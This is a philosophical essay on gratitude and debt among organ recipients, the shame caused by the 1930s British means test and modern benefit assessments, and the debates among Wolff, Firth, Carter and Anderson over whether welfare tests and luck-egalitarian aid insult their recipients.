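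Healy and Krawiec (2012), in *Custom, Contract, and Kidney Exchange*, compare kidney exchange chains to the old custom of "paying it forward". The operations don't have to happen at the same time, so a wife who promised to donate a kidney could back out once her husband had received his. Healy and Krawiec argue that the chains fit neither the usual idea of a gift nor that of a sale, which leaves their legal position uncertain.

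A chain may ease the household's debt, but the husband has given nothing back himself, and he may now feel indebted to his wife as well as to the volunteer. Healy and Krawiec do not measure how recipients feel. Outside a chain, a recipient could volunteer at a hospital or encourage others to register as donors, if their health allows.

Some recipients try to reduce their sense of debt instead of repaying it. *Donors and Recipients of Living Kidney Donation* (2011), a review of earlier interview studies, describes recipients who reminded themselves that the donor had also gained from the donation, or who played down the importance of the gift. Others marked the anniversary of the operation with a small present. Tobias's father pointed out the donor's gain on his son's behalf, and this probably worked because it was true.

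### Does the word "gift" create the debt?

Hospitals and charities often call an organ "the gift of life". *Raising aluminum foil fists* (2025) describes a quilt in a clinic waiting room covered with thank-you notes from recipients, donors and families. It argues that such language makes gratitude compulsory and leaves patients little room to be angry. According to *Organ Transplants, Sociocultural Aspects of*, Americans began calling organs gifts without thinking much about the implications, and the idea is not established in Japan or Pakistan. On this view, medicine could have spared patients the feeling of debt by describing a kidney as a treatment.

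Recipients can feel indebted even when nobody asks them to. Laura's friend had made clear that she wanted nothing back, and donors in the 2011 review generally expected no repayment or gratitude, yet some recipients felt obliged. Psychiatrists and social workers noticed the burden only gradually, as they got to know patients.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those patients had already heard organs described as gifts. A phrase on a wall could have shaped Laura's feelings whatever her friend told her. Japanese recipients may still feel an obligation even though the phrase isn't used in Japan. Researchers would need to ask the same questions of recipients in countries where people talk about organs differently.

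There is slight evidence that transplant recipients' surroundings affect how guilty they feel towards the donor. In *Factors Associated with Transplant-Specific Psychological Adaptation Among Heart and Kidney Transplant Recipients*, a study of 224 patients in Poland, Milaniak, Pawlikowska and Dębska (2026) found that kidney patients at one transplant centre scored about half a point higher for this guilt on a scale from 1 to 5. They suggest that the way staff talk to patients could explain the difference, but they did not measure this.

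Calling an organ a gift probably adds to the recipient's sense of debt but doesn't create all of it. A patient who takes antibiotics doesn't think anyone lost something so that she could have them, but Kathryn knows that two or more teenagers lost their father, and she would still know it if the kidney were called a treatment.

However, a dead donor's kidney can truthfully be described in a way that makes it less like a benefactor's present. The patient has no claim on any particular person's organs, but the health service owes her a fair place on the waiting list. If she had registered as a donor herself, she had also made strangers the same offer that the donor made. The arrangement then resembles the social insurance that Mauss admired.

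### Whether to refuse an organ

Surveys find much less distress than interviews do. Laskowski, Halbeisen and colleagues (2025), in *A large cross-sectional study on the prevalence and predictors of donor and donation images*, wrote to all 1,023 living patients of a German heart centre and analysed 407 replies. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 95 per cent felt grateful when they thought about the donor and 8 per cent felt guilty. The article's discussion puts guilt at under 5 per cent, which fits only those who agreed strongly. It attributes the low figure to German law, which keeps the donor's identity and cause of death secret.

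Guilt is not the same as a sense of debt, though, and the German survey had no questions about debt. The Polish patients, whose donors had all died, scored only 2.18 for guilt but 3.21 for responsibility towards the donor, their family or the medical staff. So a moderate sense of duty seems common, and serious distress about it seems to affect a minority. That minority may be larger than it appears in the surveys, because the most troubled patients may not have replied.

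Being unable to repay the donor is a poor reason to refuse a heart transplant. The donor is already dead, and a patient who refused would probably die while the heart went to the next suitable patient.

Kidney patients have more of a choice, because dialysis can keep them alive while they wait. De Groot and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had received a dead donor's kidney, and ten mentioned obligation towards a living donor as a reason for waiting. Four had turned down an offer from a living donor. The group had spent an average of four years on dialysis, compared with six months for those with living donors. Kidneys from living donors also tend to last longer.

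Nine of the 12 also worried about the donor's health. That is a better reason for waiting than fear of obligation, because it shows concern for the donor rather than for their own position. The fear of obligation looks weaker given that eight of the 15 people who accepted such a kidney felt closer to the donor afterwards. But the 12 who waited may have known their own families well enough to expect something different. Someone whose father already tries to run his life has good reason to avoid a debt that his father could use to justify more control.

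Refusing a kidney doesn't free a patient from obligation either. A man who turns down his wife's kidney to avoid being in her debt may still need her to drive him to dialysis three times a week. Some of the Leiden donors had hoped the transplant would make the recipient less dependent on them.

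## The British means test and Wolff's "shameful revelation"

Transplant patients can rely on a blood test to show that their kidneys have failed, but a family that asks the state for money usually has to supply its own evidence of need. In Britain in the 1930s, that evidence covered the income of everyone in the house, and an official came round to check it.

### The means test man

Most British manual workers paid into an unemployment insurance fund, and those who lost their jobs could draw benefit from it as a right. In the autumn of 1931 the government limited that right to 26 weeks. A man still out of work after that could apply for "transitional payments" of at most 29s 3d a week for a couple with three children. But his household first had to pass a means test.

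He had to declare his savings, any other income, and the income of everyone else in his home, including his wife and grown-up children. An investigating officer visited the home to check his answers, and could see whether there was a piano in the front room. The local public assistance committee then decided how much the family needed. These committees belonged to the county and borough councils, and since 1930 they had also run the Poor Law, the old system of relief for paupers.

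In Hansard (1931), the official record of Parliament, an MP tells the Minister of Labour that unemployed workers resent hearings at offices associated with the Poor Law, and asks him to use labour exchanges or municipal buildings instead. Being seen at a labour exchange would have revealed less about a claimant, because people also went there to look for work.

The test also changed relations within the family. If a father had been out of work for a year and his 20-year-old son earned 35s a week, the committee might decide that the son could spare 12s for the household and cut the father's payment by that amount. The father, who had paid insurance for years, then had to ask his son for the money. An MP in Hansard's *Household means test* speaks of "a tremendous amount of hardship" in such homes. George Orwell, in *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937), describes elderly widowers who moved out of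 their children's homes into lodgings because their ten-shilling pensions would otherwise have reduced the family's dole.

Orwell also describes the spying. Somebody saw a man feeding his neighbour's chickens while the neighbour was away and reported that he had "a job feeding chickens", and the man had great difficulty clearing himself. Ordinary favours between neighbours could look like undeclared work, so a claimant had reason to avoid them.

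According to Hansard (1932), Lancashire had taken on 224 extra clerks and investigators for this checking by the end of 1931, at about £500 a week. That sum would have paid the full rate to about 340 families of five. In Hansard's *Means test*, an MP claims that the administration cost far more than the test saved. The minister, Ernest Brown, rejects this and says that without the test there would be "many thousands more applicants". Some of those people would have had too much income to qualify. Others may have been poor enough but unwilling to face the investigator, and the money saved on them should not count in the test's favour.

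The government eventually took the test away from the Poor Law committees. An MP had asked for a "non-elected body" to run it (Hansard, 1932), and the national Unemployment Assistance Board took over in 1935. The Board kept the household test, and MPs went on complaining of "deep resentment", so the link with the Poor Law can't have been the only reason people hated it. Ministers agreed on a replacement in late 1940, according to the committee minutes *Means Test* (1940), and Britain abolished the household test in 1941.

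Labour ministers after the war believed that this had removed much of the bitterness. Means tests for individuals and couples continued, and by the 1960s officials preferred to call them "income tests". James Callaghan, then Chancellor, said there need be "no particular shame" about them, according to an article in The Independent. Freeing fathers from living off their sons' wages probably did more to reduce the bitterness than the change of name. The old test was still notorious decades later. In *How Labour is turning Britain into a land of paupers*, Clark (2004) attacked newer means-tested benefits by comparing them with it, writing that a 1930s claimant had to surrender "his dignity, his privacy and in some cases his home".

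### A present-day assessment

Eligibility for some modern benefits depends on disability instead of income or savings. Personal Independence Payment, which helps disabled people in England and Wales with their extra costs, is not means-tested, so nobody asks what a claimant's son earns. Claimants describe on a form, and usually to an assessor as well, how well they can wash, dress, use the toilet, mix with other people and make decisions about money. They get points for their difficulties. Someone who needs another person's help to wash below the waist gets two, and the standard rate for daily living requires eight, so a claimant who plays down their difficulties can lose money.

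In 2018 the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee published a report on this benefit and a related one, drawing on accounts from more than 3,500 claimants. Many found the process distressing and said the assessor's report was wrong. The committee recommended that assessors record interviews by default. People with a grievance are the most likely to write to a committee, but tribunals have agreed with the claimant in roughly two thirds of the Personal Independence Payment appeals heard in recent years. Most claimants never reach a tribunal, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of all decisions are wrong.

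A means-tested family in the 1930s had to worry about what their neighbours might find out. A disabled claimant's neighbours need not learn anything, but a stranger learns things about her that she may not have told her friends.

### Wolff's argument

Jonathan Wolff objects to a different kind of test, one based on why a person is poor. In his lecture *Social Equality*, he says he began to worry about such tests during Margaret Thatcher's government, which made unemployed people show that they were willing to work. Many egalitarian philosophers of the time were luck egalitarians, who hold that justice requires compensating people for disadvantages that come from bad luck and not from their choices. On this view, a person whose house burns down after a lightning strike can claim compensation from everybody else, while a person who loses the same amount at roulette cannot.

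Luck egalitarians drew this line partly in response to critics on the right, who had asked why taxpayers should support a man who could work but prefers to surf all day off Malibu. In Will Kymlicka's standard example, two people have equal ability and equal plots of land. One grows rich by gardening while the other plays tennis and becomes poor, and it seems unfair to make the gardener pay for the tennis. But Wolff noticed that a government he thought punitive was applying much the same distinction.

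In Wolff (1998), *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, he follows the distinction into the benefit office. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Fairness gives people a claim to support if they are poor through bad luck, but not if they are poor through choice.
2. The state must therefore find out why each claimant has no job.
3. Suppose that jobs are plentiful, so a claimant can't blame a shortage of vacancies.
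4. If she has looked hard for work and found none, the remaining explanation is that she lacks the talent or aptitude for the jobs available.
5. To get the money she must admit this to herself and then convince an official of it.
6. Doing so is shameful, and it undermines her self-respect.
7. A state that respects its citizens should not undermine their self-respect in the course of giving them what it owes them.

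This is Wolff's "shameful revelation". He concludes that fairness and respect are very likely to conflict, even in an ideal egalitarian society, and that egalitarians therefore have a reason to prefer unconditional benefits.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that jobs are plentiful. In Jarrow in 1934, an unemployed riveter could point to the closed shipyard, and nobody needed to discuss his abilities. In a boom, an unemployed worker has no such excuse. So such a test would be most humiliating in good times, when the few people still out of work are already likely to feel left behind.

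It also matters whether the claimant believes what she says. The test is meant to catch the surfer, who could turn up at the same office, claim to be hopeless at everything and find it funny. But it harms an honest woman who has had forty rejections, because she has to make the strongest case she can that she is a failure, and if she does it well she will probably convince herself too.

A discreet official could hide all this from her neighbours, but he couldn't protect her from shame.

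### Distrust and rudeness

Wolff also thinks that claims offices damage respect in ways unrelated to talent. Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, picks out two. It can be insulting for claimants to have to justify their claims constantly, because this suggests that the state doesn't trust them. Staff in existing schemes are also often very rude to claimants.

Better training and management could reduce the rudeness. Distrust is harder to remove, because an official who must separate the unlucky from the idle has to consider that any claimant might be lying. He either insults an honest claimant by doubting her or, by believing her, accepts that she is no use to any employer.

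Checks don't always insult people, though. A ticket inspector accuses passengers in shabby coats if he checks only their tickets, but not if he checks everyone's. Tax authorities check the returns of rich and poor people alike, and few accountants feel degraded by it. Wolff's point about distrust is therefore strongest where the state examines the poor closely and accepts everyone else's word. A benefits office can reduce the insult by paying claims first and then checking a random sample, though some false claims would get through.

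### Firth's reply

Joanna Firth accepts that people today would be ashamed to tell an official that they are untalented. She denies that anyone would be ashamed of this in an ideal egalitarian society, meaning one whose members embrace the principles that govern it.

Her argument rests on the claim that emotions contain beliefs, as fear contains the belief that danger is near. Shame contains the belief that one lacks a quality one needs to have worth. A man who longs to sing beautifully can sing badly without feeling ashamed if he doesn't think his worth depends on it. So the claimant will feel ashamed of lacking marketable talent only if she thinks that a person's worth depends on it. Anyone who thinks that must agree that a person who can walk is worth more than a person without legs. Egalitarians would reject this, so in a society of egalitarians the claimant could report her lack of talent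 without shame.

Firth is talking about natural talents, such as strength or raw intelligence. She leaves out hard work and ambition, partly because she is less alarmed by the idea of lazy people being ashamed to claim benefits. But talent and effort are difficult to separate in a benefits office, where a man with undiagnosed depression may look lazy to the official and to himself.

She also considers whether claimants would be embarrassed even if they weren't ashamed. She says embarrassment depends on social norms, and that most people are much less embarrassed in front of a suitable person, such as a gynaecologist. Only one official would need to know about the claimant's talents.

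Many people already say that talent doesn't determine worth, but would still be ashamed to admit that they had none. Firth suspects that they don't fully believe this. She compares them to a woman who insists that her partner is faithful but gets very jealous whenever he comes home late. Adults praise children for being clever, and some people look down on anyone who doesn't know who composed *Eine kleine Nachtmusik*.

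This reply means that no actual shame could count against Firth's conclusion, because she can say that any society whose claimants are ashamed is not yet ideal. That is a fair answer to Wolff, since he said that the shame would persist in an ideal society. But her conclusion then applies only to people who have already stopped caring about talent in the way that causes the shame.

Such a society also seems unlikely to stay that way. Firth expects people to find the belief easier to hold once it guides their institutions and public debate. But one of those institutions would be an office that decides who is talented enough to earn a living. Opticians grade people's eyesight without making anyone feel inferior, so grading need not do harm. Marketable talent, however, tends to bring admiration as well as money, and the state can redistribute only the money.

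Timothy Hinton objects that talents matter to people in a way that eye colour does not, because careers depend on them. Firth answers that a person who can't get a job will lack a career whether or not benefits are conditional. Hinton and Wolff also argue that unconditional benefits at least let such a person believe she is out of work by choice. Firth thinks only someone who has hardly applied for anything could believe this, and adds that a person who thinks she has chosen to live on benefits may be ashamed of that instead. Being told bluntly that she can't get a job might even help her, since it could spare her years of rejections and free her to study, raise a family or make music.

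This last point assumes the verdict is right. An official who tells a woman of 24 that she has no marketable talent could easily be wrong, and she might stop applying a month before somebody would have hired her.

### Changing the claimant or changing the office

Firth thinks societies should try to change people's beliefs about worth before they give up on fairness. She quotes Michael Wenham, a writer with motor neurone disease who could no longer help to lay the table. As he did less, he found that his family still valued him just as much, and he even felt that they valued him more. She also cites disability campaigners who demand support without being ashamed of needing it.

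Wenham's example shows that people can detach their worth from what they can do, even in a society that discourages it. But he learned this from people who loved him, and a claims office can't teach it to a stranger in a half-hour interview. In his lecture, Wolff adopts the historian R. H. Tawney's view that the enemies of equality are snobbery and servility, and that privilege and tyranny cause both. If Tawney is right, a campaign to improve attitudes won't achieve much while employers and officials keep the same power over the people they look down on.

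Some luck egalitarians would limit their principle. Eyal, in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*, says that most of them would oppose compensation if the state could provide it only by humiliating people and avoiding the humiliation mattered more. Firth thinks this concedes Wolff's main point, because it accepts that fairness and respect conflict and gives priority to respect. Firth is right, but a conflict with another value doesn't refute a theory, and few people have thought that only fairness matters.

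In *Shameless luck egalitarians*, Preda and Voigt (2023) defend the principle more boldly. They agree with Firth that shame over lack of talent would not fit the ethos of a luck egalitarian society. They add that some shame might still occur in a less than ideal one, but it would not undermine egalitarian commitments. Their view has some merit, since on Darwall's distinction a woman can think poorly of her abilities and still insist that she has the same claims as anyone else. Shame does more harm when it stops her from making those claims, and field experiments have tested whether stigma keeps people from applying for aid.

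### Wolff's second thoughts

Wolff returned to the argument in *Fairness, Respect and the Egalitarian Ethos Revisited* (2010), where he considered ways of assessing people's talents without shaming them, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling. Discreet meetings that helped claimants develop the abilities they did have might even raise their self-respect. He also denied that unconditional benefits were necessarily better overall.

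Wolff came to see his 1998 paper mainly as a warning that philosophers who design an ideal theory of equality and then try to apply it to an actual society can harm the people the theory is meant to help. Firth agrees but calls the conclusion obvious, and notes that Wolff himself called it "bland".

It may be obvious to philosophers, but governments have often ignored it. Each part of the household means test had a reason. Families do share their income, and a committee with limited funds would rather not pay a household that has enough. Nobody intended to send widowers of 75 into lodgings. The harm came from how families responded to the rules, and a person could have foreseen it only by thinking about how a particular household, such as one in Wigan, would respond.

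The warning is less useful as a guide to what to do, because it leaves open whether an office should stop asking its questions or ask them more kindly.

### Respect as not looking

Ian Carter, a political philosopher at the University of Pavia, offers a reason for asking less. His article *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) starts from an old puzzle. Egalitarians say that all persons deserve equal respect because they share certain capacities, such as reasoning and making choices. But people have these capacities in different degrees, so why should the respect be equal?

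John Rawls had answered that the relevant property is having the capacities to a certain minimum degree. He compared it to being inside a circle, where some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. Carter thinks we still need a reason to ignore the differences within the circle. His reason is that respecting people means treating them as opaque. Once we know that someone has the minimum, we should not look further to measure how much more they have.

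This explains how a test can wrong a person who feels no shame. Suppose Firth's ideal citizen cheerfully tells the official that she isn't clever enough for any job in the city. Firth sees no loss of respect, since the citizen's opinion of herself is unharmed. Carter can still object that the state should not have ranked her intelligence. Similarly, the gratitude of Margalit's labourer for leftovers on the ground didn't settle whether the landowner had humiliated him.

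Opacity also separates the means test from Wolff's test. A family's savings are not one of its members' capacities, so an official can count them without judging anyone's capacities. But Carter's view does not explain why the means test was hated so much. People objected to the visits, the informers and the dependence on their children, which would have been just as bad if no official had judged their abilities. Personal Independence Payment is a mixed case. Asking whether a woman can climb stairs doesn't assess her as a reasoning person, but asking whether she can make her own decisions about money comes close to doing so.

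Carter's main difficulty is that some people need help because their capacities are limited. A man with a severe learning disability may need somebody to manage his bills, and a state that refuses to look at his abilities can't provide that help. Carter allows exceptions, and one could say that the man, or a relative acting for him, agrees to have his abilities examined by asking for help. But people who can't do without help are hardly free to keep their abilities private.

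Avoiding personal questions does not guarantee respect either. The reformers who redesigned the English Poor Law in 1834 wanted a test that needed no inquiry into a man's character or circumstances. They would offer relief to the able-bodied only inside a workhouse, where conditions were worse than those of the poorest labourer outside, and treat a man's willingness to enter as proof that he was destitute. The guardians did not have to measure his talents or ask why he had no job, yet the workhouse became the most feared institution in England.

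### What an office should ask

Wolff's claim about the ideal society is the weakest part of his argument, because Firth is right that shame over talent depends on a belief that egalitarians would reject. Wolff's claim about actual societies stands, since even Firth concedes that claimants today would be ashamed. Carter's argument gives it some independent support, at least for tests of intelligence and judgement. Distrust and rudeness are further reasons to worry, and they apply even where no one asks about talent.

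The step from there to unconditional benefits is more doubtful. An equal payment to everybody would spare the woman with forty rejections from explaining herself, but it would not cover a wheelchair, a hoist and a night carer unless it were so large that no country could afford it. Somebody has to find out who needs those things. Wolff's argument does not show that the state should never ask, and a disabled person who gets no hoist because nobody asked has also been treated badly.

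A more modest conclusion is that an office should ask only for what it needs to know to help. To supply a hoist, it must know that a man can't get out of bed alone, but it doesn't need his views on why he has no career. For unemployment, it could offer a claimant a decent job or a training place, and pay her if it has none to offer, without first making her explain her failures. The offer has to be a good one, or the office will have recreated the workhouse. And if she takes the job and does it badly, someone will still have to judge whether she was unable or unwilling to do it well.

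A country could avoid that last judgement by paying everyone a basic amount and asking only about the extra costs of illness and disability. It would then have to accept that the surfer off Malibu gets the basic amount too.

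## Anderson's letters from the State Equality Board: aid that expresses pity

Wolff worried about what claimants would have to reveal to get their money. A year later, in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1999) asked why the state would be giving it to them. If the reason is insulting, the payment is an insult even if the official is kind and the form is short, or if there is no form.

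### Letters with the cheques

Like Wolff, Anderson was criticising luck egalitarians, as she named them. They disagree about which kinds of bad luck justify aid. They count serious disability from birth, and most also count having few talents that anyone will pay for. Thomas Nagel went further, hoping that someone might find a way to reduce the inequalities between the beautiful and the ugly, and Philippe Van Parijs also counts being unhappy with one's looks or personality.

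Anderson imagines that a country has put these ideas into practice, and that a letter from the "State Equality Board" explains each compensation cheque. The Board tells disabled citizens that their defects make their lives less worth living than normal people's, so the able will give them something extra. It tells untalented citizens that nobody much values what they can produce, but that productive people will share what they have made with their better abilities. It tells ugly and awkward citizens that nobody wants their company. The Board can't order anyone to marry them, but it hopes that buying things will console them, and adds that they may not be "such a loser in love" once people see how rich they are.

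In the letter to disabled people, the Board promises enough aid for at least one person to think their lives comparable to someone else's. The letter is rude, but this is a fair description of Van Parijs's actual test, which he calls undominated diversity. Suppose Alan and Bea have different abilities and traits. The state owes Alan money only if everyone in the country, including Alan, would rather have Bea's whole set than his, whatever their tastes. It must then pay him until at least one person would rather have what he has, cash included.

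Many members of the Deaf community regard sign language as the equal of speech and would not swap their abilities for any hearing person's. By Van Parijs's test, the state therefore owes deaf people no special aid, even those who would love to hear. Van Parijs accepts this strange result.

Anderson argues that these letters state the real grounds on which luck egalitarians would pay people, though none has proposed sending them. Her argument can be set out in six steps.

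1. An egalitarian state must act on principles that express equal respect for all its citizens.
2. Luck egalitarians base some people's claims to aid on the fact that their abilities, looks or personalities are worse than other people's.
3. A state that followed them would help these people because it judged them inferior in those ways.
4. Helping people because one judges them inferior expresses pity.
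5. Pity is incompatible with respect for a person's dignity.
6. Luck egalitarianism therefore fails a test that egalitarians themselves accept.

She adds that these judgements are worse coming from the state than from a rude neighbour. It is humiliating for a man if the people around him think he is a clod, and more humiliating if the government certifies that he is one.

Much of the insult in these letters comes from their wording. A civil servant could write, "You have a long-term condition that limits what you can earn, and you will receive £90 a week," and few recipients would mind. Anderson could answer that this version leaves out why the state should make up a low earner's income. A luck egalitarian who supplied that reason would have to compare the recipient with more gifted people again.

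### Pity and compassion

Anderson distinguishes pity from compassion, which a luck egalitarian might claim as his motive while insisting that he looks down on nobody. Compassion responds to someone's suffering and requires no comparison with oneself. A nurse can give morphine to a man with a crushed hand without thinking about her own hands. Pity involves the judgement that someone is worse off than oneself. When the comparison concerns things people take pride in, such as intelligence, the pitying person thinks the other is "sadly inferior to me". Both feelings can lead people to help, but only pity is condescending.

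Anderson gives two main reasons for denying that luck egalitarians act from compassion. First, compassion gives no reason to help once the suffering stops, but luck egalitarians would keep transferring money to a contented man of modest talents because other people earn more from their talents. Second, compassion doesn't depend on whose fault the suffering is. The Red Cross helps victims of war even on the side that started it, while luck egalitarians restrict their sympathy to the blameless.

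These are good reasons for thinking that luck egalitarianism isn't compassion, but they don't show that it is pity. A father who notices that one child has a smaller slice of cake, and evens up the slices, doesn't pity the child. He thinks the child has a fair claim to more. Luck egalitarians see themselves as doing the same with natural gifts. Anderson's best answer is that nobody handed these gifts out. She holds that the distribution of natural fortune is neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns only what people do in response to it. Intelligence is also more personal than a slice of cake, so it is harder to call someone's share too small without seeming to comment on him.

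### Aid owed to equals

Anderson's alternative, which she calls democratic equality, is a form of relational egalitarianism, the view that equality is mainly a matter of people relating as equals, without domination or contempt. In her view, citizens owe one another the conditions for living as free and equal members of society. These include what people need as human beings, such as food and medical care, and what they need to take part in the economy, such as education and fair pay. They also include what people need to act as citizens, such as the vote, access to buses and the ability to appear in public without shame.

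The guarantee lasts for life, and people don't lose it by being careless. It covers enough for them to stand as equals. That requires giving everyone the same number of votes, but it doesn't require teaching everyone to read literary theory.

Anderson describes what such a state would tell a man who doesn't want to buy health insurance. He has a worth nobody may disregard, and therefore a right to help in an emergency, though he is free to refuse that help. Everyone else has the same right, so he must pay his share of the tax. The state addresses him as somebody who helps others as well as somebody who may need help.

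She doesn't rewrite the Board's three letters, but her article contains enough material to do it. To a woman who uses a wheelchair, the Board might write:

"You have the same right as anyone else to use the public library. We built it with steps, which keep you out. We are supplying your wheelchair and will finish a ramp by June."

The Board now attributes the fault to the building. Anderson would judge the result by whether the woman can get in and use the library as an equal. An extra minute at the door would not matter, and no one would need to find out whether she was unhappy.

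To a low-paid cleaner, it might write:

"Other people can do their jobs because you do yours, and your wages have not reflected that. We are raising them."

Anderson gives the example that executives could not close so many deals if they had to answer their own telephones. The Board doesn't consider whether a cleaner could have been an executive.

Anderson would send no letter to a man who simply can't get a date. If people shun someone because of a facial birth defect, she would prefer to persuade the public to stop. She accepts that this may be too slow or costly, and that the state might then do better to pay for plastic surgery. But she thinks that changing the person instead of the norm insultingly suggests that the defect lies in the person, so even a democratic egalitarian can sometimes have reason to offer aid that carries an insulting message.

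Democratic equality also covers the man disabled from birth, whose case was so difficult for Mauss, because his claim doesn't depend on having worked. It does less for a newly arrived refugee, because Anderson bases the full guarantee on obligations between citizens and says that people owe everyone else humanitarian help such as famine relief. She also makes an exception for people with mental disabilities so severe that they can't act as agents, and these people depend on aid more than almost anyone.

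### If nobody sends the letters

Anderson argues mainly that it would make no difference if the Board paid people without telling them why, because self-respecting citizens would reject a society whose principles treated them as inferiors, even if those principles were kept secret. She also doubts that the Board could keep its reasons secret, since it would need something like an opinion poll to find out that nobody wanted to be Alan.

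In a reply to critics that December, Anderson (1999) supported this with the case of racially segregated schools. The US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, citing studies suggesting that segregation made black children feel inferior and hindered their learning. Anderson thinks segregation would have been wrong even if the children had been strong enough to bear it unharmed, because it branded them as inferior. In her view, whether separating children is wrong depends on the state's reason for doing it. If a flu virus gave black children a cold but threatened to kill white children, schools could separate them during the epidemic without contempt for anyone.

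Segregation was public, though, so it doesn't settle the case of letters that are never sent. A closer comparison is an uncle who pays his nephew's rent for years while writing in his diary that the boy is stupid. The nephew would probably prefer this uncle to one who thought well of him and paid nothing. But if he found the diary, he would be angry about the years before he read it as well as about what he had just learned. That suggests people care what their helpers think of them, as well as whether they find out.

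Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (2005), treats stigma as a harm to weigh against the benefit of the money. He thinks that ugly people might lose more from the stigma of compensation than they gained from the money, so the state should not pay them. Disabled and long-term unemployed people, he thinks, would almost always gain overall. This is sensible as policy, but it doesn't meet Anderson's objection, because the Board would still regard ugliness as a misfortune that deserved compensation and would withhold the money only because sending it was unkind.

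### Bad luck without inferiority

Her critics also deny that the Board has to think anyone inferior. Sobel (1999) describes a philosopher who gets a job over applicants just as talented and hard-working. He can see that they were unlucky, and even that they deserve compensation, without looking down on them, because he thinks "there but for the grace of God go I". This works well for the job, where the other applicants were as good as he was, but it is harder to apply to the Board's untalented citizens, whom the Board itself judges to be less talented than others.

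Christiano (1999) distinguishes having less worth from having less to live on, and applies the distinction to deafness. Hearing people have organised society around sound because that suits most people, which leaves deaf people with fewer means of communicating. The state can compensate for this without judging whether it is better to hear. He thinks the same reasoning applies to talent. A handloom weaver whose trade collapsed when power looms arrived was as skilful as before, and the Board could truthfully write to him that he lost his income because of the looms.

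Not every misfortune is caused by social arrangements. Christiano mentions people in chronic pain, whose condition itself makes their lives worse, and he sees no insult in saying so. He is surely right. If doctors couldn't stop the pain, most of these people wouldn't resent some extra money for comforts. Democratic equality promises them treatment and the means to take part in society, but no compensation for the pain itself. Anderson defends a similar limit by pointing out that deaf people campaign for inclusion and don't ask to be compensated for their deafness, but people in pain may well want compensation for the pain.

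Arneson (1999), one of the luck egalitarians Anderson had criticised, defends a version that he thinks needs no comparison between people. On his view, which he calls prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse the recipient's life is going on an objective scale. An official with a limited budget would still have to rank people, but emergency departments rank patients every night without insulting anyone. Arneson's scale is more worrying than a nurse's because it measures the quality of a whole life. An official who used it fully might have to tell a claimant that her life contained little worth having, as Anderson's first letter does. Arneson expects officials to lack this information and rely on rougher measures.

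Anderson accepts that neither compensation for misfortune nor priority for the worst off expresses pity in itself. She objects when the state pays people for qualities that others find repugnant or pathetic, or when it makes them prove that their plight isn't their own fault, which is an example of what Wolff calls shameful revelation.

Knight disputes both points. He says people can strongly prefer their own traits to someone else's without finding the other person's repugnant, as many would if they compared themselves with the opposite sex. But Van Parijs's test requires everyone in the country to prefer Bea's traits to Alan's, and Alan could hardly attribute that to differences in taste.

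Knight thinks that requiring people to prove they are blameless is no worse than an insurance company expecting its customers not to lie. The comparison is fair when the question is whether a man locked his front door. But when the loss is a lack of talent, the honest answer is itself humiliating, and people don't usually insure themselves against that kind of loss.

### Anderson's own tests

Democratic equality also requires someone to find out who needs help. Sobel notes that in some countries, but not others, a person may need regular showers and clean clothes to appear in public without shame. Anderson's standard therefore depends on comparing people with their neighbours, and that sounds like what she calls pity. She replies that officials would compare a person with the local norms for a dignified appearance, not with what richer people own. Knight objects that richer people set those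 norms. He may be right, but a hostel worker who hands out towels needs to know only that employers expect clean shirts, not who set that expectation.

Work is the harder case. Anderson expects most able-bodied adults to earn their income or care for dependants, and she accepts that someone must judge whether a person suspected of abusing disability benefits could hold down a job. So the woman with forty rejections might still meet an official who decides that nobody will employ her. Anderson would make such meetings rarer by training people, raising low wages and giving willing workers a qualified right to a job. The official would also decide what sort of support the woman should get, but she would keep her claim as a citizen either way. This is an improvement, though she might not notice it.

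Knight quotes Ronald Dworkin's complaint that talk of insulting the unlucky has long been "a shield for the indifference of the rich". Anderson isn't indifferent, since she wants health care for everyone and would tax great wealth heavily where it buys political influence. But she guarantees people only enough to stand as equals, and Knight thinks this could leave some of them at the bottom of the working class.

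Suppose a claimant could choose between £200 a week given for the Board's reasons and £120 a week given for Anderson's. Many people would take the £200, and Anderson's argument doesn't imply that they would be foolish to do so. She would object to the state acting on the Board's reasons.

### What fixes the message

These disputes are hard to settle partly because the two sides disagree about what makes an act express one attitude and not another.

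Arneson suggests that the attitude a theory expresses depends on the reasons for adopting it. Someone who adopts luck egalitarianism because he believes it is just would then express only a wish to do justice. But Anderson objects to the reasoning in the rule itself, which can be insulting even when the people who adopt it mean to be fair. A cricket club, for example, could sincerely want to be fair when it lets women in at half price, and still insult them if the rule is based on the assumption that they will follow only half the game.

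Good intentions are also easy to claim. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld a law requiring separate railway carriages for black and white passengers, and said that if black people saw the law as a badge of inferiority, it was only because they chose to read it that way.

Social convention, or what people generally take an act to mean, explains gestures better. A raised middle finger is rude in London whatever the person meant by it. But a new benefit may have no conventional meaning yet, and an act can be insulting even where convention treats it as acceptable, as when a whole village sees nothing wrong with throwing leftovers to a labourer.

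In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes argue instead that an act's meaning depends on how it fits with a community's other norms and practices. The giver, the recipient and even the public can miss this meaning, although they should be able to recognise it if they think hard enough.

Suppose a school sells white dinner tickets and gives blue ones to children on free meals, because this simplifies the accounts. The children can see who has which ticket. On the best interpretation, the tickets show that the school doesn't care enough about the poorer children to put up with messier accounts, even though nobody means to shame them and blue has no settled meaning.

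It is also hard to say what attitude a state has, because half the legislators who vote for a disability payment may feel pity and the other half a sense of justice. Anderson and Pildes treat the state as a collective agent responsible for what its actions express, so the reasons it publicly acts on matter more than what each legislator felt. Condescension by an AI system would raise a similar difficulty, since it might not reflect any particular person's attitude.

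Another legal scholar, Matthew Adler (2000), denied in an article with the same main title, *Expressive Theories of Law*, that the meaning of a law matters morally in itself. A law that describes some people as inferior may hurt them or encourage employers to turn them away, and a critic can object to those effects. Anderson and Pildes answered that he was mostly attacking a view they didn't hold, because he was writing about linguistic meaning, the kind that sentences have, and they were writing about the attitudes that actions reveal. Adler agreed that they had been arguing about different things.

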